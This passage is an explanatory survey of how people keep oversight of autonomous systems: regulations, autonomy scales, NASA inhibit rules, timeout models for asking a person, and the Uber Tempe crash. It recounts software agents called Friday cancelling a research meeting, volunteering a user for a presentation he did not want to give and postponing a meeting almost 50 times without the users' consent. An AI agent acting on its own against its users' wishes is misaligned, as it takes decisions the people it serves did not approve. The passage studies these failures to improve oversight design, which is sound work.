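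The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Much of the judgment can come earlier, when officials decide where and for how long a weapon may operate, so the quality of the testing matters a great deal.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and a third edition followed in 2023. The standard requires a safety case and lists many topics the developer must consider, but it does not prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The developer has to state what "safe enough" means for the product and defend that choice, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. After the product enters service, the developer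 has to keep measuring whether the safety case's assumptions hold. For example, if it assumes that cyclists rarely ride against traffic, but the vehicles encounter a cyclist doing so every day, the developer has to revise the safety case.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them during use can understand their abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use.

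An amending law has postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or critical infrastructure, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as lifts, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes, so a weapon under Directive 3000.09 would fall outside it.

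Under each of these texts, a developer would need more than a record without failures. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI controller as a safety component for a European town's water supply, a use the Act classes as high-risk. Even if the controller had run for 90 days without a failure, the company would still have to give the town's operators a way to stop it safely. That may take more than an off switch, because in a plant like NASA's, stopping the pumps for too long would kill the bacteria.

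## How adjustable autonomy is specified

Adjustable autonomy is the ability to change, while a system runs, which functions it controls and which a person controls. Freed and colleagues, who call it variable autonomy, note that a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself may make the change. For example, a company that gives a town's operators a way to stop its water controller must also decide who may stop it, which protections keep working while it is stopped, and how it takes over again.

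The crudest arrangement is a switch between autonomous and manual operation. Dorais and colleagues observe that many systems offer only this choice. The staff of NASA's water plant often needed to combine the two, for example to clear one clogged tube by hand while the software ran everything else.

### Single scales of autonomy

Engineers have often described the middle ground with a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known one, which has ten levels, in a 1978 report on undersea robots. Later authors have reworded the levels several times. The table applies them to a tube that is starting to clog in the water plant's biological processor.

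| Level | What the computer does | With a clogging tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An engineer notices the problem and deals with it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The display offers more air, a clean filter, closing the tube or waiting |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The display drops the options that would not help |
| 4 | Recommends one | The display recommends more air |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The software raises the airflow after an engineer agrees |
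| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it in time | The software announces that it will raise the airflow in five minutes |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | The software raises the airflow and tells the engineer |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The engineer finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it chooses to | The software mentions the matter only if the air fails to clear the tube |
| 10 | Acts and ignores people | The engineer never hears about it |

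The scale works well for a single decision, but a whole plant rarely has a single level of autonomy. Halfway through the water test, the software regulated the water level in the biological processor without human approval, while staff cleared the same processor's tubes by hand. The first function was at about level 7 and the second at level 1, so rating the whole processor at 4 would be inaccurate for both.

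The scale also mixes who decides with who is told. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports. The scale has no level for a system that acts only with approval and then never reports whether the action worked, although an engineer would want to know about that combination. Level 6 is also vague because it doesn't specify how long the veto period lasts, and people have much less control with ten seconds to veto than with ten hours.

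### Dimensions of autonomy

Dorais and colleagues replace the single scale with four measures, which they illustrate with a rover:

- How complex its commands are. "Find evidence of stratification in a rock" demands more of the rover than "go straight 10 meters".
- How many subsystems it controls. A rover that runs its scientific instruments as well as its wheels has more autonomy than one that runs only its wheels.
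- When it overrides manual control, for example by refusing a command that would damage it.
- How long it can operate by itself.

Freed and colleagues add that autonomy can vary in what resources and time a system may use, when it asks a person for information or help, how closely the subsystems under automatic control are connected, and who selects, orders, performs and ends each task.

A system can score high on one measure of autonomy and low on another. One rover might accept only simple driving commands but run for a year without attention, while another might accept an order to look for stratified rock but need approval before every drive. A specification can record each setting separately, so nobody needs to decide which rover is more autonomous.

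The connections between subsystems matter as much as their number. In NASA's 1997 chamber test, the crew and the waste incinerator drew on the same stored oxygen. A person who took over the incinerator's supply therefore also decided how much was left for the crew, even if the software still controlled the crew's supply.

A person can also take over very small parts of a system's work. Dorais and colleagues describe IpexT, a prototype for managing satellite communications during crises. It normally ran by itself, but operators could control anything from where a satellite beam was aimed to the priority and quality of a single call.

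*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a separate level of automation for each. At the water plant, for instance, sensors collected pressure readings automatically, while staff chose which tube to clear and cleared it by hand. The scheduler that the controls team later built took over the analysis, the choice and most of the action.

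Considering the stages separately shows that a person's approval is a weak check on automatic sensing and analysis unless that person can examine them independently. Suppose the scheduler asked an engineer to approve each burst of air. This would be level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the system acts only with human approval. If a faulty sensor made tube 3 look the most clogged, the engineer would see a sensible recommendation and approve it. She could catch the mistake only if she had other information about the tubes.

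The boundaries between the stages are not always clear. The scheduler's ranking of the tubes was both an analysis and a choice, because the top-ranked tube got the next burst of air.

### What a specification has to fix

A list of settings describes a system at one moment, so designers also have to write rules for changing the settings safely. The table gives an invented set of rules for an engineer who takes over the feed pump of a water plant to recalibrate it.

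| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Who may change control | The engineer on duty, and only from inside the laboratory |
| Preconditions | The tank level is normal and nobody is repairing a neighbouring unit |
| Duration | 30 minutes, which the engineer may extend once |
| What stays protected | The high-water shutdown still works |
| What the system reports | Who has control, how much time is left, and any warning on which the software would normally act |
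| Conditions for resuming | The measured flow matches the pump setting, and the engineer has confirmed the position of each hand valve |

The acceptable time depends on the function. Thirty minutes is harmless for a plant whose bacteria can live for five hours without feed water, but far too long for a pump that cools a reactor.

In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues put several of these rules into a form that software could read. They started from the written procedures that International Space Station crews and ground controllers follow. A procedure consists of steps, and each step consists of instructions, such as sending a command or checking a reading. At the time, people carried out every action by hand. The team extended the format so that one document held the information that either a person or a program would need to carry out an instruction.

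Each instruction could have one of three settings. Under "manual", a person did the work and told the software when they had finished. Under "automated", the software sent the command and watched the readings for the expected effect. Under "consent", the software did the same, but only after a person approved. Some instructions, such as one to check whether the crew could smell smoke, almost had to be manual.

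Procedure writers limited which settings an operator could choose. An instruction had to stay manual if no sensor could detect its effect, or if the mission's flight rules reserved it for people. Within those limits, operators could change the settings without rewriting the procedure, and so without certifying it again. This is a considerable advantage where recertification is slow, because a team that gains confidence in one step can automate it and leave the rest unchanged.

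An instruction without its own setting took the setting of its step, and a step without its own setting took the setting of the procedure. This saves work, but an operator who changes a procedure from "manual" to "automated" may change dozens of instructions without looking at them. A display that lists the affected instructions before the change takes effect would reduce this danger.

Writing down preconditions was the most revealing part of the work. A procedure might tell the crew to close an isolation valve and then open a flow valve. The order might be essential, or the procedure's writer might have chosen it because it was easy to remember. If a program may rearrange or skip steps, its specification must state which is the case. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that the procedures often left this out because crews learned it in training. Writing the specification therefore forced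 the team to record this unwritten knowledge, which would help a new crew member as much as a program.

The team tried two of these procedures on a detailed simulation of the station's electrical system. After a switch tripped and cut the power to everything beyond it, they ran the fault procedure once with every step manual and once with some steps automated. The trial showed that the same document worked for both, but it was not designed to show which was safer.

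The three settings still leave much unspecified. Operators could change them only before a procedure started, and a setting had no expiry date. If a person refused consent, the software stopped the whole procedure and exited. Stopping is a reasonable response to a doubtful command, but after a power failure it might leave useful equipment switched off. A fuller specification would state what the software should do after a refusal, such as offering the manual method.

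### The staff purge

An inhibit is a deliberate, limited suspension of an automatic action. Staff at the water plant, for example, needed one when they cleared the biological processor's tubes by hand, or "purged" them, because the resulting low pressure would otherwise have shut the processor down.

Bonasso and colleagues describe the solution. They added a line of text, "Purge By Staff", to the plant's main display. Selecting it set a flag in the software's memory and started a twenty-minute timer. While the flag was present, the software still gave the low-pressure warning but did not shut anything down. When the timer ran out, it removed the flag. A simple version looks like this:

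```
when someone selects "Purge By Staff":
    staff_purge = yes
    start a 20-minute timer

when the timer runs out:
    staff_purge = no

at every pressure check:
    if pressure is below the low limit:
        show the low-pressure warning
        if staff_purge = no:
            shut down the biological processor
```

The rule is well designed. It suspends only one shutdown, so a tube's pumps would still stop if its pressure became dangerously high. The suspension also ends automatically, which protects the plant if a staff member finishes the purge and forgets to turn the shutdown back on.

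Suppose a hose splits three minutes after the purge begins. The pressure falls and the software shows its warning, but the staff expect this warning during a purge, so they have no reason to treat this one differently. The software will not stop the pumps for another 17 minutes. At the next check after the timer runs out, the software detects that the pressure is still low and shuts the processor down.

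The plant was fairly safe during those 17 minutes only because someone was standing beside it. A person clearing the tubes would probably notice water on the floor. The plant accepted commands only from inside the laboratory, so nobody could start the inhibit from home and leave the plant without a shutdown or anyone watching. If the team had later allowed remote commands, it would also have needed to reconsider the staff purge.

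A second, lower pressure limit could shorten the leak. If ordinary purges never took the pressure below a certain value, the software could still trigger a shutdown whenever the pressure fell below it. The engineers would first have to measure the pressure during some purges, and the pressure in a slow leak might not fall to the second limit.

Small changes to the code can also defeat the rule. If the software reacted only at the moment the pressure crossed the limit, rather than at every check, it would miss the split hose. The pressure would cross the limit during the purge, while the shutdown was suspended, and would not cross it again, so the processor would stay unprotected against this leak even after the timer ran out.

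Two purges in quick succession cause the opposite problem. Suppose a second staff member selects "Purge By Staff" 15 minutes after the first. If each selection starts its own timer, the first timer removes the flag five minutes into the second purge, and the processor shuts down while someone is working on it. Restarting a single timer avoids this, but lets people extend the inhibit indefinitely by selecting "Purge By Staff" repeatedly. A daily limit on total inhibit time would prevent that.

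The process industries have formal rules for the same situation. IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in places such as refineries and chemical plants, allows a plant to keep running with a protection bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough in the meantime. For example, a worker might watch a pressure gauge with a stop button within reach. Operators need to know how long the bypass may last and what to do before removing it. Someone has to authorise each bypass, the system has to indicate it, and the plant has to keep a log. The bypass switches must require a key or password.

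The staff purge already had a time limit and an indicator on the display, and in practice someone was present. To meet the standard, the team would also have needed to analyse the hazards, restrict who could use the function and record each use. That would have been excessive for a laboratory prototype, where a missed shutdown mainly risked harming some bacteria and damaging the floor. In a refinery, a forgotten bypass can kill people, and the log lets the next shift find it.

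Automatic expiry suited the water plant because the plant could be shut down safely for at least a few hours. It would be a bad rule for a machine that is dangerous to stop. If someone suspends an alarm-driven shutdown on a hospital ventilator, the software should not switch the ventilator off just because a timer has run out. It would be better to sound an alarm and require a person to decide.

### Resuming after manual work

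Removing a flag restores a protection, but it does not update the software's record of what people have done in the meantime. Freed and colleagues worry about forgotten valves and also about less obvious changes. For example, a person working with a robot may put a tool down slightly off the expected angle. The software's record is then wrong, even though nobody has made a mistake, and the robot reaches for the tool in slightly the wrong place.

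Freed and colleagues recommend carrying out manual tasks through the control software wherever possible. If an engineer opens a valve by clicking on a screen, the software registers the change. When a person has to use a wrench, the software can monitor the sensors during the work or update its record afterwards. If no sensor covers the change, the software can infer it from other readings or prompt someone to report it.

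A careful return to automatic control might proceed as follows:

1. Keep the equipment in a safe state while the software reads every sensor.
2. Compare the readings with what the manual task should have produced.
3. Ask the person about anything that has no sensor.
4. Make a small, reversible test movement, such as running a pump slowly for a few seconds.
5. Resume only if the results agree, and otherwise stay in the safe state and report the disagreement.

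In step 3, asking "Is hand valve 3 open or closed?" makes a tired engineer more likely to go and look than asking "Have you finished?", to which he may just answer yes. When an answer contradicts a sensor, the software should not automatically accept either, because people misread valves and sensors fail.

Planning can make the handover easier. Freed and colleagues describe an ideal system that plans the human tasks as well as its own. It works until it needs a person, notifies that person, and waits in a safe state until the person is ready. Freed and colleagues also recommend a shared display that lists each task, who is responsible for it and what effect it should have. If the display shows that clearing a tube should lower its pressure, and the pressure stays high, that is a reason for both the staff and the software to stop before moving on.

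The sensors this requires are hard to add later. According to Freed and colleagues, converting manually controlled hardware to variable autonomy is costly and slow, so designers should plan for it from the beginning. The hand-operated valves on the water plant's tubes, for example, were convenient for people but awkward for software to track.

### Permissions, obligations and interdependence

Engineers can write many of these rules as policies, separately from the program that controls the equipment. Bradshaw and others at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition developed a system of this kind called KAoS. Its policies state what a person or program may or may not do, and what it must do or need not do. For the staff purge, the policies might be:

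- Staff in the laboratory may suspend the low-pressure shutdown.
- Nobody may suspend it for more than 20 minutes at a time.
- The software must show the low-pressure warning whenever the pressure is too low.
- The software need not shut the processor down during a suspension.

People can change a policy without reprogramming the plant, and a program can check whether two policies conflict. For example, if a later policy required the software to shut down at any sign of a leak, the check could show that this policy conflicts with the staff purge.

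Developers have recently applied the same idea to AI agents. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, presents a small language in which each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The staff purge would fit this pattern fairly easily. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, returns to a single scale, with five levels defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who watches it. This improves on scales that describe only what the machine does, but an agent that edits files freely and needs approval to send email would still be at two levels at once.

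Policies are a good way to record decisions, but designers can't use them to work out which decisions to make. All four policies above could be correctly enforced, and the software could meet its obligation to warn the staff about a real leak, even if the staff ignored the warning.

Coactive design, introduced by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), starts instead from the premise that the interdependence of people and machines should guide the design of the machine's autonomous abilities. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a fuller account of how to design support for that interdependence. In practice, designers go through a task and ask what each party needs to be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

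Applying the method to the staff purge would soon reveal the problem of the useless warning. The software needs input showing when a purge starts, which tube it involves and when the work is finished. The staff need the software to keep running, but also to alert them to any pressure drop that a purge would not explain. An ordinary low-pressure warning does not meet that need. A designer who starts from policies can reach the same conclusion, but must think of the question unprompted.

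Coactive design also conflicts with the advice of the NASA engineers Freed and colleagues, who recommend that designers aim for the highest level of autonomy possible and fall back on people where necessary. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tested whether more autonomy always improves a team's performance.

Each of the 24 participants, all students, worked with a software agent in a simple computer game. The pair had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a given order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. The agent never made a mistake at its own tasks, but it reported a task to its partner only after completing it. Every participant played with four versions of the agent. The least autonomous needed a command for each movement, while the second most autonomous could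 search for a colour or deliver a block by itself. The most autonomous needed only one command and then chose its own tasks.

Participants found the most autonomous agent the least demanding to work with, but also the hardest to follow. It got in their way far more often than the others did, and participant and agent sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour. Fifteen participants thought they had performed best with the third version, and only four chose the fourth.

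The experiment's evidence on speed is weaker than its evidence on coordination and preference. The third version had the shortest average time, but the differences were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83% of participants were fastest with a version other than the most autonomous one, but with four versions, chance alone would produce about 75%.

It also does not show that a less autonomous agent is better. The researchers deliberately left out almost all communication, and the fourth agent might have done well if it had announced which block it was fetching. This supports their main argument, that designers should decide what an agent tells its partner at the same time as they decide what it does alone. An agent designed this way could still be highly autonomous.

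### How long to wait for a person

A person sometimes does not answer when a system needs a decision from them. The specification therefore has to state how long the system waits and what it does next.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe learning this from Electric Elves, a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. Friday often had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better, but might be driving or out of range.

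At first, Friday learned from examples when to act and when to ask its user. If it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a fixed limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted without an answer. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned for postponing did not account for the annoyance.

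Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should weigh the value of a good answer against the cost of waiting for it. Suppose the system asks a person, waits until time *T*, and then acts if there has been no reply. In a simplified form of their model, the expected value of this plan is:

EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + (1 − *F*(*T*)) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

*Q*ₕ is the value of the person's decision, and *Q*ₐ is the value of the system's. *W*(*t*) is the loss from delaying the decision until time *t*. *f*(*t*) describes how likely a reply is at each moment, and *F*(*T*) is the probability that it arrives by time *T*. The integral covers cases where the person replies in time, and the remaining term covers those where the system has to act.

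At the best deadline, waiting slightly longer brings as much benefit as it costs. Setting the derivative of EU(*T*) to zero gives:

[*f*(*T*) / (1 − *F*(*T*))] × (*Q*ₕ − *Q*ₐ) = *W*′(*T*)

The left side is the chance of a reply in the next minute, given that none has come yet, multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be. The right side is how much another minute of waiting worsens the outcome.

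For example, suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the system's is worth 6, and waiting *t* minutes reduces either value by 0.02*t*², so long delays matter much more than short ones. If reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, the chance of a reply in the next minute is always about one in ten. The condition becomes 0.1 × 4 = 0.04*T*, so the best deadline is 10 minutes. The formula reduces to EU(*T*) = 6 + 0.4*T*e^(−*T*/10).

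| Deadline | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 6.00 |
| 5 minutes | 7.21 |
| 10 minutes | 7.47 |
| 20 minutes | 7.08 |
| 30 minutes | 6.60 |
| Never act | 6.00 |

In the table, any deadline between 5 and 20 minutes works reasonably well, and waiting forever is no better than not asking.

A person who replies more slowly should get less time to answer, because each further minute of waiting is less likely to produce a reply. If the mean reply time rises to 30 minutes, the best deadline falls to about three minutes and twenty seconds. The delay affects everyone else, which justifies the shorter deadline even though it may seem unfair to the slower person.

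The fixed limit in Electric Elves failed mainly because some automatic decisions were much worse than others. Suppose that wrongly cancelling a meeting is so harmful that the system's own decision has an expected value of −50. With the other numbers unchanged, a five-minute deadline gives an expected value of about −27. The best deadline is two and a half hours, which gives about 6 and in effect means waiting for the person. A five-minute limit that is sensible for lunch orders would therefore be disastrous for meetings.

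A system can also postpone an action to give its user more time to answer. Friday could delay a meeting by 15 minutes, at some inconvenience to the other participants. In the worked example, suppose that after 10 minutes without a reply the system can accept a penalty of 0.5 to restart the waiting penalty from zero. The 2 units already lost are the same for both options, so they can be left out of the comparison. Acting immediately is worth 6, while asking again with a new 10-minute deadline is worth 7.47 − 0.5 = 6.97, so postponing once is worthwhile. Further postponements can also seem worthwhile if the system does not account for the growing irritation of the people kept waiting, as happened with the Friday that made nearly 50 postponements.

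For the working system, Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, which plans a whole sequence of actions when their results are uncertain. The system ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about who should have control. The researchers judged those decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and errors in handling meetings usually have less serious consequences than errors in controlling pumps.

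The simple formula leaves out several things that a specification would need to cover:

- It includes no cost for interrupting the person. In the worked example, asking improves the expected value by 1.47 at most, so a question that causes more disruption than that is not worth asking.
- It assumes that the system knows how good its own decisions are. A Friday that had learned too broad a rule from a few examples would overestimate *Q*ₐ and act too soon.
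- It treats each question separately. If a plant sends one engineer ten questions at once, the replies will be slower than any estimate based on single questions.
- It ignores late replies. If the engineer answers a few seconds after the system has acted, somebody must already have decided whether her answer reverses the action.

The exponential distribution is also doubtful, since it implies that someone who has been silent for an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as someone who has just received the question. Long silence usually suggests that the person is asleep or has lost the connection. If there is a 20% chance that no reply will ever come, and the other numbers stay the same, the best deadline falls from 10 minutes to about 6.7.

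Some users of Electric Elves wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them rather than be left to the calculation, so Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid or require an action. These constraints work like the permissions and obligations in KAoS, and they suit cases where a mistake would be too serious to risk for the sake of saving a few minutes of waiting.

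A person may answer badly even when the question is guaranteed to reach them. The worked example values every human reply at 10, whether the engineer has followed the plant all morning or has just been woken by the question. The full model of Scerri and colleagues allows the value to change over time, but someone still has to estimate how well a person will decide under those conditions.

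## Whether a person kept as a safeguard can do the job

Developers often answer doubts about an autonomous system by putting a person beside it who can step in. The argument for this safeguard has four premises:

1. The system will sometimes fail.
2. A person will notice the failure.
3. The person will understand it in time.
4. The person will be able to prevent the harm, or at least limit it.

Small weaknesses in these premises add up. Suppose a system has a dangerous failure once in 1,000 hours. The person watching it notices 90% of the failures, understands 90% of those in time, and acts effectively on 90% of the ones she understands. She then prevents harm in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of cases, and harm still occurs about once in 3,700 hours. To make the system ten times safer, with harm only once in 10,000 hours, she would have to succeed at each step about 96.5% of the time. This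 calculation leaves out any harm she causes by stepping in when nothing is wrong.

### How often the system fails

How often an autonomous system fails matters because rare failures are harder to watch for. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists how far test cars in California drove between disengagements, when the automation gives up control or a person takes it. In 2017 Mercedes-Benz's cars averaged 4.5 miles and Waymo's 5,596. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a Mercedes operator would have had a disengagement every 11 minutes, and a Waymo operator one every 28 eight-hour shifts. Many disengagements are precautions, so the figures don't show how often the cars would have crashed if no one had taken over.

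The Waymo operator had a harder job because the car was better. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and to be able to take over.

Better automation can still be safer overall, even if people catch a smaller share of its failures. Suppose one system fails 100 times a year and people catch 90% of the failures, which leaves ten uncaught. An improved version fails once a year, but people catch only 30% of its failures, which leaves 0.7 uncaught. A developer who assumed that people would still catch 90% would predict 0.1, which is too low by a factor of seven.

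### Noticing a rare fault

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before driverless cars. She explained that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch for rare faults and handle the most difficult ones, with less practice than they had when they ran the plant by hand.

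Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She cites the work of Norman Mackworth. In his best-known experiment, from the 1940s, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw it. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one.

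These results are milder than Bainbridge's wording suggests, since people still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps after an hour and a half. But Mackworth's participants knew exactly what to look for, and a jump came every two and a half minutes on average. Someone who waits weeks for a fault of an unknown kind may do much worse. On the other hand, a road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, which may make it easier to stay attentive.

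Alarms can replace some of the human monitoring, but somebody then has to notice if an alarm stops working. Plant managers have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller may speed up the feed pump and keep the level normal for days. The level falls only once the pump is at full speed, and by then the leak may be serious. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to monitor for unusual trends and to fail obviously.

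### Understanding the fault and acting on it

A person may look straight at a hazard and still not realise that she has to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes, then met a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the automation did not handle. Twenty-one of them crashed while looking at the obstacle. Neither instructions about the car's limits nor reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel prevented these crashes.

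Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, so the crash rate on a real road could be lower. Still, the experiment shows that a camera tracking someone's gaze cannot confirm that she is ready to intervene.

Understanding a plant also takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran processes by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automatic control must make decisions without this knowledge.

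Skill is another problem. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge argues that after months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The operator will also usually be taking over because something is wrong, so she will need more skill than usual.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this from four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the software's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and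 22.4% of the later ones.

The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software's prompt, which would be just as worrying in people meant to catch its mistakes.

Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot include faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than set responses for extreme situations. Training may therefore be most expensive for the systems that least often need a person to intervene.

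### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

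The car was a Volvo that drove itself along mapped routes, with one safety driver, whom Uber called an operator. Uber required her to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
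| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
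| About 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators routinely encountered them. An operator whose trust was calibrated to this hazard would have had little trust in the software.

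Uber suppressed braking for a second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe. The software did not alert the operator during that second.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber could have solved these problems earlier, since it solved them after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with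 Volvo to decide which system would have priority.

With the Volvo system off, the design relied on the operator to notice the woman before the software recognised the danger. The operator took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel, so an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late for the operator to stop.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator kept as a safeguard did not notice the woman in time. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

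The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But the show began before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a long watch, as it did for Mackworth's participants.

Uber had good reason to expect its operators to be inattentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless somebody reported a problem. It allowed four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. In autumn 2017 it removed the second operator from each car, which let it run more cars, and gave that person's recording task to the driver.

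The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

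When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking. These changes made inattention less likely and less dangerous.

### The water engineers who stopped watching

The engineers of NASA's water plant also stopped watching once they trusted the automation, and were then slow to diagnose faults. Freed and colleagues describe several kinds of help that the controls team gave them:

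- Schematic displays on their office computers showed tank levels and pump speeds on a diagram of the plant. Clicking on a component brought up more detail.
- Event histories let them plot past readings and look up errors by time, so they could see what had changed just before a fault.
- Audible and visible alarms at first reported only that a display had lost its data connection. After the team added watchdog timers, they also reported when parts of the control software had lost contact with each other.
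- Reference notes by the lead controls engineer explained how to judge whether the software was healthy. Engineers could open them from the schematics.

The alarms helped people notice a fault, and the other tools helped them understand it. Nobody seems to have measured how much time the tools saved. Bonasso and colleagues thought the displays would have been more useful if they had shown the goals of the software's higher levels. Near the end of the test, the team put the software's log of procedures on the web for two weeks, but no important fault occurred in that time.

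These tools suited the plant because it changed slowly. The evaporator's heaters took five minutes to warm the air and at least ten to cool down, and changes to the whole system took hours or days to show their effects. The watchdog timers could also put equipment into a protected state until somebody came. So an engineer usually had time to open the schematic, plot the night's pressures and call a colleague.

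A person might take a minute to read a plot, and in that time a car at 44 mph travels almost three-quarters of a mile. In Tempe, less than six seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact. Ordinary drivers handle emergencies in a few seconds, but they are already steering and know what is around them.

Bainbridge similarly distinguishes failures by how much time they leave the operator. Manual shutdown is practical if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can memorize a few responses that give them more time. A failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. She thinks engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

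Occasional checks could still have helped Uber catch a problem that lasted longer. An operator's habit of using a phone at work may continue for weeks, so a supervisor who watched ten minutes of video between shifts might have noticed it in time.

### Who takes the blame

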